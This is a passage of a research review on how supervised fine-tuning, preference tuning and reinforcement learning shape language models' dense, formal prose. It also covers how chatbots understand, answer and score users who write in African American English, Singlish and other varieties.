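British and Australian spelling received a larger average bonus than African American English and Singlish. After adjusting for the length of each reply and how likely it had been before DPO, the researchers found a difference of 0.009 to 0.047 per token across all ten lineages. Without the adjustment, the difference was positive in nine. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose update raised the probability of unlikely replies in general, including those in dialect.

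They suggest that the update favours varieties with more prestige, since listeners tend to look down on African American English and Singlish. But the update might instead penalize larger departures from the standard form. British spelling changes only a few letters, as in "colour", while African American English differs in grammar. Singlish particles such as "lah" are word-level differences, like British spellings, yet the two got bonuses of opposite sign in seven lineages. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because a particle is more noticeable than an extra "u". A fairer comparison would use two varieties that differ from Standard American English in similar ways but have different prestige.

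The difference between the spellings and the dialects also appeared with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it isn't specific to preference tuning. In OLMo 2 1B and 7B, the unadjusted difference was larger for SFT than for direct preference optimization (DPO).

### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues registered their predictions before the main experiment, and several were wrong. They expected the gap between the prestige cues, including informal Standard English, and the stigmatized varieties to widen most at the preference stage. The gap narrowed in all ten lineages, because matching of the prestige cues fell while matching of the stigmatized varieties was already too low to fall much. In the seven lineages with a public base model, more of the narrowing came at SFT than at DPO, though that comparison again depends on how the base model was prompted.

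They had also expected dialect speakers to get more formal replies than people who wrote equally informal Standard English. After DPO, the replies to dialect speakers were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons. This weakens the idea that models respond to dialect by becoming more formal, since they seem to give everyone much the same kind of answer.

The statistical test planned for the update showed a clear preference for prestige varieties in only two of the ten lineages. A test added later was positive in all ten. There is a good reason for the later test, which compares replies to the same request, but another group should repeat it on new models before anyone treats the result as settled.

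### Adding pairs that reward dialect

All the evidence so far comes from models that other people trained. To test cause and effect, the researchers reran DPO themselves on OLMo 2 1B. They started from the official SFT checkpoint, used the official recipe with 120,000 of its preference pairs, and added new pairs. In each new pair, the user wrote in African American English or Singlish, the preferred answer used the same variety, and the rejected answer had the same content in Standard English. In control runs, both answers were in Standard English.

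They kept some dialect features out of the new pairs so that they could test whether the model had learned to match the user more generally:

| Pairs added | Share of all pairs | Effect on matching of the withheld features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.8% | No detectable effect |
| 5,000 | 4% | No detectable effect |
| 20,000 | 14% | +0.001, indistinguishable from zero |
| 60,000 | 33% | +0.043 on average |

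They had predicted that the effect would grow steadily with the number of pairs. It appeared only at the largest number, which they added after registering the plan, and it ranged from 0.023 to 0.090 across the four training runs.

The model also learned the wrong lesson in part. Standard English users now got up to about one dialect feature per 100 words. Singlish speakers got between 1.1 and 9.5 times as many features as they had used themselves, while speakers of African American English got less than half. (The researchers then designed a more balanced set of pairs to prevent this.)

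The experiment shows that preference data can change how a model adapts to its user. It doesn't explain why the original data made models adapt less to informal English, because it left the original pairs unchanged. An explicit penalty on dialect probably isn't why replies lack dialect. The dialect detectors flagged under 1% of the prompts in three of the preference datasets, and many of those were probably false positives. For the flagged prompts in the OLMo 2 data, the preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same amount of African American English. A general preference for a certain kind of answer seems more likely, but testing that would require a rerun with the answers in the original pairs matched for register.

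### Other evidence on single stages

A study of fiction found a similar sequence with a continuation test. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, gave four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model the openings of 3,023 *New Yorker* stories, along with smaller sets of stories by less established writers. They used maximum mean discrepancy, as Nieth and colleagues did, but applied it to a neural network's representation of style instead of grammatical features. For the *New Yorker* stories, the distance from the human continuations was:

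| Checkpoint | Distance from human style |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.25 |
| SFT | 0.41 |
| DPO | 0.53 |
| RLVR | 0.52 |

The step from base to SFT is again hard to interpret, because the base model got only the story while the others also got an instruction. The rise at DPO is easier to interpret, and RLVR again made little difference. The base model's low score also makes it look a bit better than it was. According to Li and colleagues, its stories varied so much that as a group they overlapped with the human ones.

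These distances measure how much styles differ, but not in which direction. The tuned models' continuations of *New Yorker* stories ended up closer in style to ordinary amateur fiction than to literary fiction, which isn't the same as moving from speech towards dense prose.

The decline that Shaikh and colleagues found in Mistral 7B's timing of follow-up questions and similar acts also came during DPO.

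The stage that causes the change may differ between models. Karouzos and colleagues studied how varied a model's answers are and found that the stage with the largest loss of variety depended on the training data. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that it depended on model size. *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that in the first OLMo model, SFT had little effect on variety and DPO made sentence structure less varied. If register behaves the same way, a result for OLMo 2 won't necessarily hold for a model fine-tuned on different examples.

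A habit may also begin at one stage and become stronger or weaker at another. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced odd behaviour in Tülu 3, such as answering ordinary requests with computer code, to accidental patterns in its SFT data. The habits persisted through the later stages. SFT examples could likewise introduce dense prose, and preference tuning could then make it more common.

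### The missing analysis

Neither Milička and colleagues nor Nieth and colleagues tested the stages between the base and tuned models. Anand and colleagues found a pattern in tuned models' internal activity that they link to AI-like style, but it reflects the combined effect of all post-training stages. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) notes that little research has examined how instruction tuning and RLHF affect the variety of grammar in models' output, let alone its register. The obvious next step is to score every checkpoint of one model on all of Biber's dimensions, and the necessary tools and models are free.

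*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a stage-by-stage analysis of register. It measures 25 properties of answers by Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 after SFT, DPO and RLVR, including the mix of parts of speech and the use of function words. But it reports how far apart the models' answers are, not whether the answers contain more nouns or fewer pronouns after each stage. If both models doubled their nouns at the DPO stage, the distance between them might not change. The same answers could be rescored with Biber's features to measure such changes.

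Such a study would have to account for the length of answers. *Camels in a Changing Climate* (2023) reports that DPO made Tülu 2's answers longer, and longer answers may contain more lists and explanations. Word length would be a good feature to measure, because longer words count towards the informational end of Biber's first dimension, and Nieth and colleagues found that all seven of their tuned models used longer words than people did in every register. Some versions of Olmo 3 were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or DPO, so researchers could examine the effect of reinforcement learning separately.

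Kou and colleagues print a few replies that suggest what a full analysis might find. When the user with the theatre-loving sister asked for advice, the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B began, "I'm sorry to hear about your financial situation, but I'm here to help!" The DPO version began with an 18-word subject about handling the situation, followed by "presents a delicate balance". Its reply to the Standard English version of the request opened with a 15-word subject. The SFT replies sound like someone talking, and the DPO replies sound like an advice column. In these examples, the denser prose appeared at the preference-tuning stage, but a few replies from one small model can't establish a trend.

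## Why would training favour dense, composed prose?

Nobody has shown why tuned models write so densely. Raters may prefer dense prose or trust bookish words, the example answers may already be composed writing, or training on mathematics and code may reward brevity. The mathematics of preference tuning makes it plausible that a slight preference among raters can become a strong tendency in the model, but the evidence that raters prefer dense prose is much weaker.

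Any explanation also has to account for differences between grammatical features and between registers. Nieth and colleagues found that tuned models overused participial clauses and nominalizations in every register, except for the Qwen models in stories. But the models used ordinary nouns more than people did in conversation, stories and instructions, and less in research introductions.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

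Suppose people compare two answers to the same question. The Bradley–Terry model, a common way to turn such choices into rewards, gives each answer a reward *r* and assumes that:

> share choosing answer 1 = exp(r₁) ÷ (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

If the rewards are equal, people choose each answer half the time. Only the gap between the rewards matters, and it follows from the choices:

> r₁ − r₂ = ln(share choosing answer 1 ÷ share choosing answer 2)

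RLHF then looks for the model that maximizes:

> average reward − β × distance from the reference model

The reference is normally the model as it stood after SFT. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from the reference's. The number β sets the cost of moving. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution:

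> tuned probability of an answer = reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible answers to that prompt add up to 1. It cancels out when we compare two answers to the same prompt:

> new odds = old odds × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

DPO has the same optimum. When β is small, the objective only weakly penalises moving away from the reference, so even a tiny reward gap can change the odds a lot.

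Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, measured one such gap. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts, and listed the words the tuned version used more. "Nuanced", for example, went from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words. They then had the tuned model write hundreds of versions of each of 50 other abstracts, and threw out any that contained notorious AI words such as "delve". They made 30 pairs from the rest, each matching a version full of the listed words with one of similar length that had few of them.

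They recruited 400 people to choose between the versions, 90% from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices. People chose the version with more of the listed words 52.4% of the time.

The reward gap is therefore ln(52.4 ÷ 47.6) = 0.096. If β is 0.1, the odds change by a factor of exp(0.096 ÷ 0.1), or about 2.6. A model that had written the two versions equally often would now write the one with more of these words 72% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

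| β | Odds multiplied by | Share of the version with more of the listed words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 55% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% |
| 0.04 | 11 | 92% |

With a β of 1, the model just reproduces the raters' split. Any smaller value exaggerates it.

This calculation assumes that the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters, that the reward matches their preference exactly, and that training reaches the optimum. It also assumes that only the listed words affect the reward. Real training can stop well short of the optimum, and a reward model can overestimate or underestimate the gap.

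The 52.4% is also less certain than it looks. Juzek and Ward's main test treats the choices as independent, but each person judged up to 20 pairs, and all the pairs came from the same set of 30. They ran a second analysis that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but the significance they report is for a difference from 0%, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. The figures from that analysis imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which gives a 95% interval from roughly 49% to 55.5%. With a β of 0.1, the formula widens that interval to between 43% and 90%.

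The results for "nuanced" count against the idea that tuned models overuse words because raters like them. When the version with more of the listed words contained "nuanced", raters chose it only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this afterwards, so it needs a separate test, but "nuanced" had the largest rise of any word on their list.

Even if the 52.4% figure were reliable, it would be evidence only about word choice. Both versions in each pair were scientific abstracts by the same tuned model, so the choices can't show whether raters prefer dense prose to conversational prose. The versions may also have differed in grammar, which the study didn't control.

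### When the reward model gets the raters wrong

Training might favour dense prose even if raters don't like it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) looked at 2,500 examples from a dataset that developers use to train reward models. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, annotators had picked that answer 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, they had picked it 65.5% of the time.

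Those answers may have been better in other ways, so the researchers also made pairs that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. In one example, the plain version begins "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure" and the jargon version begins "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Across the five features, the average correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. For jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in more than half of the pairs.

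A reward model could develop a bias towards dense prose if knowledgeable answers tend to contain technical terms. Raters would choose those answers for their information, but the reward model would learn to give higher scores to answers with technical terms. Preference tuning would then make the language model write more densely, even though the raters would have preferred the same information in plain words.

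*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) proposes that complex language may affect annotators more directly, by leading them to think that the writer is intelligent and therefore that the content is true. An annotator checking an unfamiliar subject in a hurry has little else to judge by. People in Bharadwaj and colleagues' controlled comparisons had a simpler task, since both versions contained much the same information.

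Raters may like conversational answers too. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, lists longer, more confident and more conversational answers as ones voters may favour. This preference should make models' prose less dense if "conversational" means the grammar of speech, but an answer can also be friendly and dense at once. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' example of flattery, the model writes, "It's truly amazing how perfectly exercise aligns with optimal health outcomes". The contraction and "truly" are chatty, while "optimal health outcomes" is a formal, dense noun phrase. Rewarding warmth could add chatty words without changing the noun phrases.

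### Do models learn prestigious words?

English often has both a plain Germanic word and a more formal one from French or Latin for the same idea, such as "ask" and "inquire", or "begin" and "commence". French came into English through the ruling class, and words of French or Latin origin still tend to sound more educated. If raters trust educated-sounding answers, preference tuning should favour these words. These words are also often longer, which would lower a text's score on Biber's first dimension even if its sentence structure stayed the same.

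Ming, Hernandez and Juzek (2026), in *Isolating LLM Lexical Bias*, looked for this shift in six model families. They gave the base and tuned versions the first halves of 42,000 medical abstracts and compared the continuations with the real second halves. To stop one repetitive abstract from distorting the results, they measured how often a word appeared at least once in a 50-word passage. Their Triangulated Preference Shift combines three of these rates:

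> score = the smaller of (tuned − human) and (tuned − base), minus any excess of base over human

Here are three invented words, with the percentage of passages that contain each:

| | Human | Base | Tuned | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overused only after tuning | 2 | 2 | 8 | 6 − 0 = 6 |
| Already overused by the base model | 2 | 6 | 8 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Brought up to the human rate by tuning | 8 | 2 | 8 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

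A high score means that the tuned model uses the word more than both people and the base model do. A low score is harder to interpret. The second word became more common after base training but still has a negative score, because the base model's excess lowers the score twice, once by narrowing the gap between the tuned and base models and again when it is subtracted.

The highest-scoring words included "furthermore", "additionally", "highlight" and "crucial", along with grammatical words such as "to" and "these". Ming and colleagues then looked up the origins of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in Wiktionary. In most word classes and model families, the tuned versions used a larger share of Romance words (those from French or Latin) than the base versions.

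Llama 3.1 was the exception overall, as its total Romance share fell. Its nouns and adverbs became more Romance, but they made up a smaller part of its vocabulary. A single percentage for the whole text would have hidden the change within each class.

The shift towards Romance words is only an indirect sign of prestige. Tuned models also favour "furthermore", "highlight" and "underscore", which are all Germanic. Ming and colleagues didn't ask anyone which words sounded prestigious, and they present the idea as one possible interpretation. Their evidence also comes from medical abstracts, where authors need Latinate terms whether or not they find them prestigious. But models use formal vocabulary in other texts too. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) reports that models' answers to neutral questions were about as formal as their answers framed for news or school, on measures that included Latinate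 words.

An explanation based on prestige would also fit the findings on dialect. The DPO update in Kou and colleagues' study tended to favour British spelling over dialect grammar, and *Rejected Dialects* (2025) found that reward models favour mainstream English even when the user writes in African American English.

Despite its name, the Triangulated Preference Shift can't separate the effects of preference tuning from those of instruction tuning, as Ming and colleagues acknowledge. It compares a base model with a released model, and a companion paper by Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, uses "instruct" for models that have been through both stages. Instruction tuning alone could have produced every high score.

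Juzek and Ward's word list has the same problem. They consider preference tuning the most plausible cause because nobody had linked the other steps to word overuse, but that is a weak reason to rule out SFT.

Ai2 has released the intermediate checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one of the six families, so the preference stage could easily be measured separately for at least that model. The same formula would work with the SFT version in place of the base model and the DPO version in place of the tuned one. Both versions could also have the same prompt. In the published comparison, tuned models received an instruction and base models received only the abstract.

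### Example answers are composed too

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) could make a model's prose denser without anyone preferring dense prose. People write the example answers with time to plan and revise, or another tuned model generates them. If most of these answers resemble help pages and short essays, fine-tuning narrows the base model's range of writing to those styles.

Formatting may also make prose denser, because list items often have no verb and actions turn into nouns. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a sentence about exercise as a list, "improved mood" became "Mood elevation". A model that has learned from many such lists could keep using noun phrases like this in ordinary paragraphs.

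*The Last Fingerprint* tests a similar idea with punctuation. Its author, E. M. Freeburg, argues that models learn to divide up text from markdown, the system of symbols that many websites use for headings, lists and bold type. When the model has to write plain paragraphs, he suggests, em dashes do some of the same work. Twelve models wrote essays of about 1,000 words, first freely and then with an instruction to use only flowing prose:

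| Model | Formatting marks per 1,000 words, free | With the instruction | Em dashes per 1,000 words, free | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3 | 0 | 10.6 | 9.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.5 | 0 | 7.0 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0 | 0 | 9.1 | 0.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4.1 dropped the formatting but kept most of the dashes, as Freeburg's account predicts. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped both. The eight published human essays in the comparison averaged 3.2 dashes per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.3 to 17.1, so even GPT-4.1's rate is within the human range.

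The Llama results make it hard to attribute dense prose to formatting. Llama 3.3 70B used no headings, lists, bold type or em dashes in its essays, yet it was one of the models that overused nominalizations and participial clauses in Nieth and colleagues' study. In Llama 3.1 8B, tuning reduced the formatting from 28 marks across ten essays to 5. Meta's training evidently reduced formatting while leaving or creating dense prose, though both are habits of structured documents.

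The wording of the example answers could still matter, though its effect would differ from model to model. Kou and colleagues' sample replies from OLMo 2 1B don't fit this explanation well, because the SFT version sounded like someone talking and the dense phrasing appeared after DPO. For that model, the examples either weren't very dense or hadn't yet had much effect.

### Does training on mathematics and code compress language?

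People who work with coding agents call the agents' clipped, technical English "Claudish". According to the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng built a translator to make it easier to read. Clark and colleagues suggest that this style comes from training on tasks with checkable answers. Such training rewards a correct result whether or not a person could follow the explanation. Models can also work with only a limited amount of text, so saying more in fewer tokens could help them solve longer problems.

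Their first experiment, published in October 2026, examined chats, coding sessions and school essays for constructions that are known to slow readers down. Many of these are shorter than the alternatives:

| Construction | Example from a model | Longer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | put it in the calendar |
| A thing doing what only living beings do | "this asymmetry bites" | this asymmetry causes problems |
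| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | the job that you hate |

Almost all the recent Claude, GPT and open models used such constructions more often than back-translated versions of their own sentences did. They also used rare word combinations more often than people did, and more often made things the subjects of verbs like "bite". The people in that comparison were American school students writing essays, so the writers' age probably accounts for some of the difference. The effects were smaller in essays than in chats and coding sessions, perhaps because a model has more to compress in the longer exchanges.

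Among the Olmo 3 models, most of these constructions and unusual word combinations became more common from the base model to the chat model to the reasoning model. The reasoning model used them about as much as the leading commercial models did. However, the chat and reasoning models are separate branches, not successive training stages, and both were trained on written-out reasoning. Because of a technical fault, the reasoning model also ran with a different system prompt from the others. The comparison fits the idea that reasoning training compresses language, but it doesn't isolate the effect of that training.

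Claude Opus 5.5 had lower rates than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons, eight of them by a clear margin. So newer models don't necessarily write more compressed prose. Outsiders can't tell what Anthropic changed, but Clark and colleagues point out that developers can reward clear communication as well as correct answers.

Their second experiment tests the mechanism directly. They trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. For each event, a longer and a shorter sentence were both correct, such as "knew that the answer was wrong" and "knew the answer was wrong". The reward was:

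> reward = 1 if the sentence is correct and in the right format, otherwise 0, minus λ × number of tokens

The formula for preference tuning applies here too. Leaving out one token raises the reward by λ, so at the optimum the odds of the shorter version grow by a factor of exp(λ ÷ β). With a β of 0.04, a model that began with a 50% preference would end up here:

| Penalty per token (λ) | Predicted share of the shorter version |
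|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.01 | 56% |
| 0.03 | 68% |
| 0.1 | 92% |

The trained models moved towards the shorter versions as the penalty increased. With β set to 0, nothing kept the model close to its starting point, and it left out "that" more than 98% of the time at every penalty above zero. People keep or leave out "that" depending on the context, and are more likely to keep it when the words that follow are hard to predict.

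The model also left out "that" after "sure" and "so", although it hadn't been trained on such sentences. Only one of four less closely related choices changed. With β at 0, the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It didn't shift towards shorter active sentences or replace "in order to" with "to". It already preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so there was little room for change. A length penalty can therefore teach a model particular ways to save words, but there is little sign here that it teaches a general preference for shorter wording.

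In the runs with no penalty (β = 0), answers were equally checkable, but the share of short answers ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the random seed. Checkable rewards alone gave no consistent push towards brevity. The explanation for commercial models therefore depends on whether something in their training penalises extra tokens, and companies don't publish enough to settle that.

Reasoning training is also a poor explanation for the older results. GPT-4o and Llama 3 already overused nominalizations in 2024, before reasoning models were common. RLVR made little difference to how the OLMo models matched informal users or to the style of their stories. According to Clark and colleagues, training on human feedback tends to reward longer answers rather than compressed ones. The long, balanced sentences of GPT-4o and the clipped phrases of a coding agent may be dense for different reasons.

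Biber's first dimension could miss the clipped kind, because a dropped "that" counts as an involved feature. Take this sentence:

> Priya said the ticket machine software update plan needed board approval.

The sentence omits "that", as casual speech does, but it also stacks five nouns before "needed". A model that learned to save tokens in both ways could score as more involved while becoming harder to read.

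### A reward that shortened sentences

Preference tuning doesn't always favour dense prose, and its effect may depend on the judge and the task. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found a case where the language became simpler in several ways. They took 156 moral dilemmas from four classic novels and had a tuned Gemma 4 model argue each one from five ethical standpoints. For every prompt, the model wrote eight arguments and compared every pair for quality. The reward combined these judgments with a penalty for arguments longer than the others in the group.

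The model went through the dilemmas twice. The researchers compared its answers on the second pass with those on the first, using 101 features, many of them Biber's. The ranges below cover the five ethical standpoints:

| Feature | Change from first to second pass |
|---|---|
| Sentence length | −5% to −8% |
| Participles after a noun, as in "duties owed to strangers" | −19% to −41% |
| Passives with "by" | −8% to −25% |
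| Prepositions | −4% to −9% |
| "Must" and "should" | +24% to +49% |

Subordination also fell, by 0.72 standard deviations. Several of these changes run against the usual direction of tuning, but the answers didn't become conversational. "Because", an involved feature, became rarer, while bold type and bullet points became more common. The model had learned to state judgements, and its average answer grew from 780 words to 1,078.

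Most of the changes followed the reward, with a correlation of 0.61 across features between how much the judge favoured a feature and how much it changed. The judge favoured "must" and "should" most. Training on synthetic dilemmas instead produced most of the same changes, so the style didn't come from the nineteenth-century novels.

The experiment used one small model, trained once for each set-up, and the model served as its own judge. A separate judge might have favoured something else. The comparison also begins partway through training, so it leaves out any changes during the first pass.

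Some habits spread without any reward. Bullet points became more common even though the judge slightly disfavoured them. Answers grew longer because the length penalty compared each answer only with the seven others for the same prompt, so when all eight grew together, none lost points. Developers who find a habit in a finished model therefore can't assume that a rater or judge favoured it.

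## What does the change mean for users who speak differently?

Chatbots usually reply in standard English to people who write in African American English, Singlish or Indian English. Speakers disagree about whether that is a problem, and many prefer a standard reply. There is better evidence for two other harms. Models solve slightly fewer problems when people pose them in African American English, and writing suggestions make Indian writers sound more American.

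A speaker of African American English who asks a chatbot for help with a letter to her landlord may care whether it understands her, whether its advice is as good as what other people get, whether it answers in her variety of English, and whether the finished letter still sounds like her. A chatbot could give her excellent advice in standard English but rewrite her letter in a lawyer's formal style.

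### Being understood

The largest known gap is in speech recognition. *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 test in which systems from companies including Apple and Google had an error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Typing avoids that problem, but a model still has to process unfamiliar grammar and vocabulary.

Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested this with transcripts of a guessing game. One player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and the other tries to guess it. The researchers cut each transcript just before the correct guess and asked a model for the word. The base version of Mistral 7B got about 8% right whether the players were American, Nigerian or Indian. SFT helped with all three groups, but not equally:

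| Model after SFT | Gain, American players | Gain, Nigerian players | Gain, Indian players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

Across the models tested, the gap between groups grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1 points. Preference tuning changed the scores much less than supervised fine-tuning (SFT) did.

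SFT may have revealed a gap that already existed. A model that gets only 8% right can't show a 17-point gap, so the base models may already have understood American players better but played the game too poorly for it to show. The three groups also played separate games, and some may have been easier to guess. These models date from 2023, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) suggests that models rarely miss the meaning of dialect altogether. The study used a model that turns texts into lists of numbers, giving similar lists to texts with similar meanings. Tweets in African American English had an average similarity of 0.92 to their rewrites in standard English, compared with about 0.41 for unrelated texts.

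Dialect was still harder for models to predict. Across nine base models, the average loss per token was about 0.56 higher for problems in African American English than for the same problems in standard English. Since loss is the negative logarithm of probability, the typical token was about 43% less likely (e^−0.56 ≈ 0.57). A model can assign a sentence a low probability and still interpret it correctly, so this result alone doesn't show that anyone got a worse answer.

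### Getting equally good answers

Yang gave models problems in mathematics, algorithms, logic and planning, each in both standard and African American English. Small open models' accuracy was 3.09 percentage points lower in African American English, or roughly 37 more wrong answers on about 1,200 problems. Scrambling some of the characters in the standard version, or translating it, lowered accuracy by at most 1.23 points, so unfamiliar spelling probably isn't the whole explanation. Yang found a gap in every model family tested, including GPT-5.5.

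One possible cause of the accuracy gap was the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, because it breaks dialect spellings into more pieces. Yang made nine models read every text one character at a time, which removes this difference. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the tokenizer doesn't seem to cause it. But the models were trained with their usual tokenizers, and the test can't undo any effect of that training.

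An answer can also be correct and still talk down to the user. For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024), native speakers of ten varieties of English rated GPT-3.5's replies to messages in their own variety. On average, replies to the eight non-standard varieties scored worse than replies to Standard American and British English:

| Quality | Difference from replies to standard varieties |
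|---|---|
| Demeaning content | 25% worse |
| Stereotyping | 19% worse |
| Condescension | 15% worse |
| Understanding of the message | 9% worse |
| Naturalness | 8% worse |
| Respect | 10% better |

Some of these differences may come from the content of the messages, since the standard ones were Reddit posts about cities, while many of the others were personal letters or text messages. A chatbot's reply to a stranger's family news could easily sound more patronizing than its reply to a question about restaurants. Each variety also had its own raters, who may have used the scale differently. Yang's test avoids both problems by posing the same questions in both varieties and checking the answers, but it can't measure condescension.

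Models may also be biased against people who speak a dialect. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, compared sentences in seven German dialects with standard German versions. All the models they tested associated dialect speakers with negative traits, and the bias also affected the models' decisions about those speakers. The bias was stronger when the researchers explicitly described someone as a dialect speaker than when they only included text in the dialect.

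Preference tuning could make such problems worse if the reward model is less reliable for some users. *Rejected Dialects* tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers where one was known to be better. When a program converted the requests and answers into African American English, all 17 picked the better answer less often, by 4 percentage points on average. The drop was statistically significant in 12. In one example, where the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer "1234" higher in the dialect version. In real training, though, the answers would usually be in standard English even when the request wasn't, so the test probably doesn't show how large the problem is in practice.

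### Matching style without matching dialect

Some research seems to contradict the finding that replies stay standard. Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 Gemma and Llama models take over one speaker's part in dialogues from films, radio interviews and a collection written by English learners. The models reused significantly more of the other speaker's words than the original human replies did in 79% of comparisons, and matched the length of the other speaker's turn more closely in 62.5%.

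For features such as length and the rate of pronouns, the researchers used this score:

> similarity = 1 − |a − b| ÷ (a + b)

Here *a* and *b* are the values for the two turns. If one speaker writes 10 words and the other replies with 30, the similarity in length is 1 − 20 ÷ 40 = 0.5.

Tuned models generally converged less than base models. This often brought them closer to human behaviour, because the base models had converged more than people did. The exception was proper nouns, which tuned models repeated more than base models or people did.

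These measures don't include dialect features. Suppose a user writes, "My landlord keep raising the rent, and I ain't got no lease. What should I tell him?" and the model replies, "Tell him you don't have a lease, and ask for the new rent in writing." Both texts contain personal pronouns, articles, a negation and "and", and the reply repeats "rent" and "lease", so it matches the user well on these measures. But the user's message has three features of African American English ("keep" without an "s", "ain't" and the double negative), and the reply has none. Kou and colleagues would not count it as matching the dialect.

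Blevins's study of real ChatGPT conversations used a different score:

> convergence = share of replies with a feature when the previous message had it − share of all replies with it

ChatGPT's convergence score for negation in English was 0.213, which means that if half of all its replies contained a negation, about 71% would contain one after a user had used one. Its average score was 0.068 for function words, compared with 0.035 for its users, and 0.442 for common nouns, compared with 0.141. ChatGPT also converged more than its users in the other seven languages tested. Its higher noun score may be partly due to the length of its replies, because a long answer about a printer will almost certainly include the word "printer".

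In Fleisig and colleagues' study, GPT-3.5's replies retained 78% of the Standard American features in users' messages and 72% of the Standard British ones. For the other eight varieties, the figure ranged from 16% for Indian English to 2% for Jamaican English. This contrast overstates how much the model adapted to standard speakers, because many of the "American" features are ordinary standard grammar that it would have used with anyone, such as the "s" in "that helps". Distinctively British spelling is a fairer test of adaptation. It appeared in 45% of the British users' messages but only about 5% of the replies.

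Chatbots don't always reply in standard English, however. Kou and colleagues found that five commercial chatbots partly matched Nigerian Pidgin in their replies, with convergence ratios from 0.116 to 0.502, compared with at most 0.009 for African American English. The chatbots may treat Pidgin as a separate language and African American English as casual or incorrect English, but the ratios alone can't confirm that.

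### Do reward models penalize dialect?

In *Rejected Dialects*, all 17 reward models scored answers in standard English higher on average than the same answers in African American English when the request was in African American English. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) ranged from 0.34 to 0.85.

But a program had written the dialect answers, and the reward models may have scored them lower because they were awkward. With real tweets and speech by African American English speakers, six of the models scored the standard rewrites higher, nine scored the originals higher, and two showed no clear difference. However, these texts weren't answers to anything. A better test would use answers written by speakers of the dialect.

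Yang tested ten reward models by changing the dialect of the question and keeping the answer the same. The models tended to give higher scores when algorithm questions were in standard English and when logic and planning questions were in African American English, but the differences were small. This is consistent with the earlier result. A penalty on answering in dialect matters more for training because it changes the reward gaps between answers to a dialect speaker, whereas lowering all those answers' scores by the same small amount leaves the gaps unchanged.

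### Should a chatbot answer in kind?

Some see replies in standard English as a form of exclusion. *Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that such replies reinforce the belief that there is one correct way to communicate. If models also work worse in other varieties of English, users have a practical reason to switch to the standard one, even when nobody asks them to. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) agrees that AI can reproduce such beliefs but also sees some opportunities to challenge them.

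Others worry that a model imitating a user's dialect will caricature it. When Fleisig and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to match the style of each message, raters scored its replies 9% higher for stereotyping and 6% lower for comprehension than its replies without that instruction. When both models imitated the user's style, GPT-4 scored higher than GPT-3.5 for comprehension, but also 18% higher for stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called a reply's "super exaggerated Singlish" slightly cringeworthy, while a Nigerian rater was glad that ChatGPT almost responded "like people like me". The study didn't include GPT-4 without the instruction, so it doesn't show how much worse imitation made GPT-4's replies.

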